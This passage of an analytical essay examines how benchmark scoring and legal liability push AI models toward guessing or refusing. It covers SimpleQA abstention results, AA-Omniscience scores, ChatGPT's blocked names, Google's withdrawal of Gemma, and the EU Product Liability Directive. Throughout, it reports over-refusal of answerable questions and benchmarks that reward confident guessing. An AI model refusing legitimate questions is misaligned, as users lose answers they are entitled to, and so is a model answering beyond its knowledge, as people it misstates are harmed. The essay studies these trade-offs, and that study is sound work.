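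Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 1 point at 50% confidence, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, which does not fit its own formula.) They want these penalties in the tests developers already compete on, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would do little if a cautious model still lost points on all the others.

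In a follow-up, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple way to reduce errors. They had each of four models answer the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the model abstained. The published scores imply these results:

| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
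|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 61% | 28% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 42% | 44% and 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 36% | 47% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 34% | 30% and 20% |

A developer that competes on accuracy would reject the check, because it lowers every figure in the middle column. But with a penalty of 1 point per error, the check raises GPT-5's score from 5 to 28. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones, while Gemini gave 19 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones. The lost right answers are over-refusals, because the models could have given them. For Gemini, the check is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

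The models were also overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. Some of the apparent errors were probably faults in SimpleQA's answer key, but the models clearly answered many questions they should have declined. A stated threshold of 90% does not help much if a model is "95% sure" of answers that are right 60% of the time. Ordinary training may contribute to this. According to research reviewed in *I-CALM* (2026), training on human ratings can make a model's language more overconfident.

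*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* concedes that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A provider could state one for them in the model's standing instructions, higher for medicine than for film trivia. But researchers trained a model on many different thresholds and found that it behaved the same whichever one they gave it.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure partly to how the training method adjusts scores. The model answers the same question several times, and the method subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose half of the attempts are wrong and half are abstentions. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the scores are −1 and 0, which become −1 and +1 after the adjustment. With a penalty of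 9, the scores are −9 and 0, which also become −1 and +1, so the model gets the same training signal even though the penalty is nine times as large.

He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they also gradually shrank the rewards for high thresholds during training. As they raised the stated target from 10% to 90%, a small model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but it would still fail a legal requirement of 90% accuracy on answered questions, even while refusing about half of the questions it was asked.

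### How often current models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The benchmarking firm behind it removed questions that had become too easy and published new results in October 2026. From the figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, one can work out roughly how the most accurate model and the model with the best net score divide their answers:

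| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 14 |

Claude is the better choice if a wrong answer does little harm, and Gemini is better once a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. It is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. The rate leaves out questions the model got fully right, so Claude is wrong on less than 69% of all questions. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

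The test does not measure over-refusal directly, which would require making Gemini guess on the questions it declined and counting its correct answers. The results are also poor evidence about liability, because Google and Anthropic face much the same laws in their main markets, yet one company's model abstains far more often than the other's. Differences in training probably explain most of the gap.

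### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped working when a conversation included the name David Mayer. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported the same for two law professors, whose names ended a chat even if they came up halfway through. An Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database attributed this to a fixed filter that interrupted the model's output. Willison (2024) noted that the filter affected the consumer apps but not the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models.

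The evidence about why OpenAI blocked each name varies a great deal:

| Name | What is known |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood | He threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed to filter such claims |
| Jonathan Turley | He complained publicly that ChatGPT had defamed him |
| Guido Scorza | He had described how to use the GDPR to have OpenAI delete his data |
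| Jonathan Zittrain | He had made no complaint or request and did not know why he was on the list |
| David Faber | No known complaint |
| David Mayer | OpenAI told The Guardian that a tool had flagged the name by mistake |

Hood, an Australian mayor, had in fact exposed the bribery. eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024) reports that OpenAI agreed to filter his name in April 2023, within the 28-day deadline he had set, and that this was "possibly" the first block on a name. Only his name on the list has a documented link between a threatened lawsuit and a filter. Such a link is plausible for Turley, but Scorza's case points to data protection law instead.

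Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report, is more confident about the cause. After Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called his explanation speculation, Edwards replied that the filter began with Hood and that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. But OpenAI's silence is weak confirmation, and Edwards's account does not explain why Zittrain was on the list.

A block on a name is much cruder than a threshold, because it applies even when the model is certain to be right. But a block costs little money, and OpenAI probably earned almost nothing from questions about Hood.

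### The withdrawal of Gemma

Gemma is a Google model whose weights developers can download. In autumn 2025, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn found that it had invented criminal allegations against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. She wrote to Google's chief executive and called the output defamatory. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Google said Gemma was not meant for consumers' factual questions, and that developers could still use it through Google's programming interface.

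The letter and the removal are well documented, and their timing makes it very likely that the letter led to the removal. It is less clear whether Google feared a lawsuit. Blackburn had not sued, and as a public figure she would have had to prove actual malice. She had political influence, though, and had already questioned a Google representative about Gemma at a Senate hearing. Three weeks after the removal, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) said that Google had still not given her a meaningful reply. Bad publicity could also have been enough to prompt the removal, regardless of the legal risk.

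Google limited who could easily ask Gemma a question, but it did not change how the model answered. Developers could still get the same weights.

### AI Overviews that disappeared

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading health information. For example, they listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Google then removed the overviews for two searches about those ranges, and Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found that neither search produced one a few days later. According to Android Authority, Google removed overviews only for the flagged phrases and kept them for other health searches.

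Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* reports that Google told The Guardian it does not comment on individual removals. The removals followed a newspaper investigation, not a lawsuit, so fear of liability is only one possible reason for them, and ordinary quality control is another.

After the Munich injunction, Manic (2026) predicted in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that answer engines would become cautious and stop naming businesses they could not clearly identify. That would be a rational response to a high *L*, but James Keene's lawsuit suggests the opposite. Bot Mutiny reports his allegation that Google's overviews were still making false claims about him in late September 2026, about a year after his case had reached federal court. If he is right, the pending lawsuit did not lead Google to block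 his name.

### How to isolate the effect of liability

None of these episodes separates the effect of liability from that of bad press, political pressure or a routine correction. A better test would compare refusals before and after a legal change with refusals somewhere the change did not apply. For example, a researcher could have asked Google the same 1,000 questions about companies from locations in Germany and Austria, before and after the Munich ruling. Suppose refusals rose from 10% to 25% in Germany and from 10% to 14% in Austria. The four-point rise in Austria would reflect general changes to the product, so the ruling might explain the other 11 points of Germany's 15-point rise.

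The researcher should also ask about museums and other subjects nobody sues over. If refusals rose just as much for those, the cause would probably be a new model. Even this design would miss some of the effect if Google responded to the ruling by changing its product everywhere.

Private settlements make it harder to study how liability changes what models will answer. Media law scholar Nina Brown expects AI companies to settle any claim they might lose, according to The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?*. Outsiders then don't learn what the company paid or what it changed. Other cases end without a judgment because the plaintiff drops them. Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google over an AI summary that he said falsely called him a sex offender. He dropped the case in August, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac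 ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

### Strict liability, negligence and notice

The legal rule determines which errors the provider pays for, and so which questions it has a reason to refuse. Suppose a right answer about a local business is worth 1 to the user and 0.1 to the provider, while a wrong one costs the business 9. It is then best for society if the model answers only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

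| Rule | When the provider pays | It answers when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Never | 0% |
| Strict liability | After every wrong answer | 98.9% |
| Negligence, if courts consider it careless to answer below 90% | After a wrong answer given below 90% | 90% |
| Notice-based duty | After repeating an error that somebody reported | 0% before the report, 98.9% after it |

Strict liability produces the most refusals, but it gives the provider the strongest reason to improve its answers. At a 95% chance of being right, the provider would lose 0.355 on average by answering, so it would refuse. If comparing the answer with its source costs 0.03 and raises that chance to 99.5%, the provider would gain about 0.02 by checking and answering, and the user would get a more reliable answer instead of a refusal. Refusals are therefore most likely where checking is expensive or impossible.

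Negligence gives the ideal result in the table only because the court knows the right threshold and the model's chance of being right. In practice, courts look at what they can observe, such as testing and industry custom. In *Walters*, OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination counted in its favour. If a company can satisfy the court with such general precautions, each extra answer adds no liability, so the company has no reason to refuse a question on which the model is only guessing. The economist Steven Shavell identified this weakness in 1980. Under negligence, a firm often considers only how carefully it carries out a risky activity, whereas strict liability makes it consider how much of the activity to undertake.

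Under a notice-based duty, a company can answer freely until somebody complains and then block the answer, much as OpenAI did for Hood. This avoids widespread refusals, but people who never learn of a false statement about them get no protection. It can also discourage companies from checking their own output, because finding a false accusation in an internal test might count as knowing about it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting companies that promptly correct the errors they find themselves.

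### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen a form of liability without fault for physical harm from software. Its new rules cover products first supplied or used in the EU after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. An update that substantially changes an older system can bring it under the new rules.

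An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a single wrong answer is not automatically a defect.

The Directive makes it easier to prove that a product was defective. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence the court has ordered it to disclose, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely. A breach of the AI Act's accuracy duty might therefore help the claimant's case once that duty applies.

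Disclaimers protect manufacturers much less in product liability cases than manufacturers want them to in defamation cases, because a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. This would be hard to argue about hallucination in general, because developers themselves warn about it.

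Liability covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Financial loss alone is not enough, and neither is a breach of privacy. Companies cannot claim for their own losses.

The hardest question is whether the Directive covers a false statement at all. Its introduction says that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In *Krone* (2021), the EU Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive. A newspaper column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

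AI companies can argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The injured person can reply that a columnist writes the advice before the newspaper prints it, while a chatbot's answer comes from running the software, and that the Directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Her argument is strongest when the software exists to calculate something. Until the Court rules on it, the likely results are:

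| False output | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| Insulin software calculates 40 units instead of 4, and the patient is injured | Probably |
| A general chatbot gives the same dose in conversation, with the same result | Disputed |
| An e-book prints the same dose | No |
| A chatbot invents a tax rule, and the user pays a €5,000 penalty | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A chatbot falsely calls a woman a thief, and she loses her job | No, unless she suffers a medically recognised injury and the Court also treats the answer as part of the product |

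The Directive therefore gives providers a reason to be careful about doses and electrical repairs, but almost none about reputations or tax. People harmed by errors about reputations or tax can still rely on other laws. If the Court decides that conversation is only information, a manufacturer could reduce its liability by replacing a tested dose calculator with a chatbot that discusses doses, which would make patients less safe.

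### Who should pay for errors

The economic case for liability is strongest when the person harmed is not a customer. Users who get bad answers can switch to another chatbot, but a caterer whom a chatbot falsely accuses of theft has no business to take elsewhere. Without liability, the company has little financial reason to prevent her loss, even if checking the accusation against the pages the chatbot linked to would cost a fraction of a cent.

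The main argument against liability is that people rarely sue over a missing answer. A man's family may claim damages if a chatbot wrongly tells him that his chest pain is harmless, but they probably won't if it refuses to discuss the pain and he stays at home. Courts therefore see the harm from errors far more often than the harm from refusals. Liability may also favour large companies, which can treat settlements as a running cost, while a single lawsuit can put a small developer out of business.

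Techdirt argues that users should be liable instead if they publish or act on output without checking it. This rule is reasonable for a journalist who prints a chatbot's accusation, but it would not help the rejected job applicant in the earlier example, who never learns what the chatbot wrote.

A safe harbour is a compromise in which a company avoids liability if it follows specified steps. American copyright law has one for websites that promptly remove infringing material after a valid notice. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect AI developers from some claims over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish details of their models' design and limitations. Companies would know in advance what to do and would have less reason to refuse harmless questions. But they might do only what is required, and publishing a model's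 limitations does not make its next answer more accurate. A safe harbour would work better if it depended on results, such as whether the pages linked in an overview support its claims.

Insurance could also reduce excessive caution, because it replaces a small chance of a ruinous claim with a predictable premium. An insurer might charge less for a chatbot that makes fewer errors, which would reward accuracy without a court case. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and court cases have produced very few. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a general business policy that usually pays for libel claims.

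The effect of such an exclusion depends on how much the company has to lose. A medium-sized firm that could not survive a $5 million judgment may switch off its chatbot, even if the expected loss is small. A start-up with only $200,000 may keep its chatbot running. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 million of harm, the expected harm is $500. But the start-up can lose only its $200,000, so its own expected loss is $20. It will behave as if errors cost one twenty-fifth of what they do, and its chatbot may answer questions that a better-funded competitor's would refuse.
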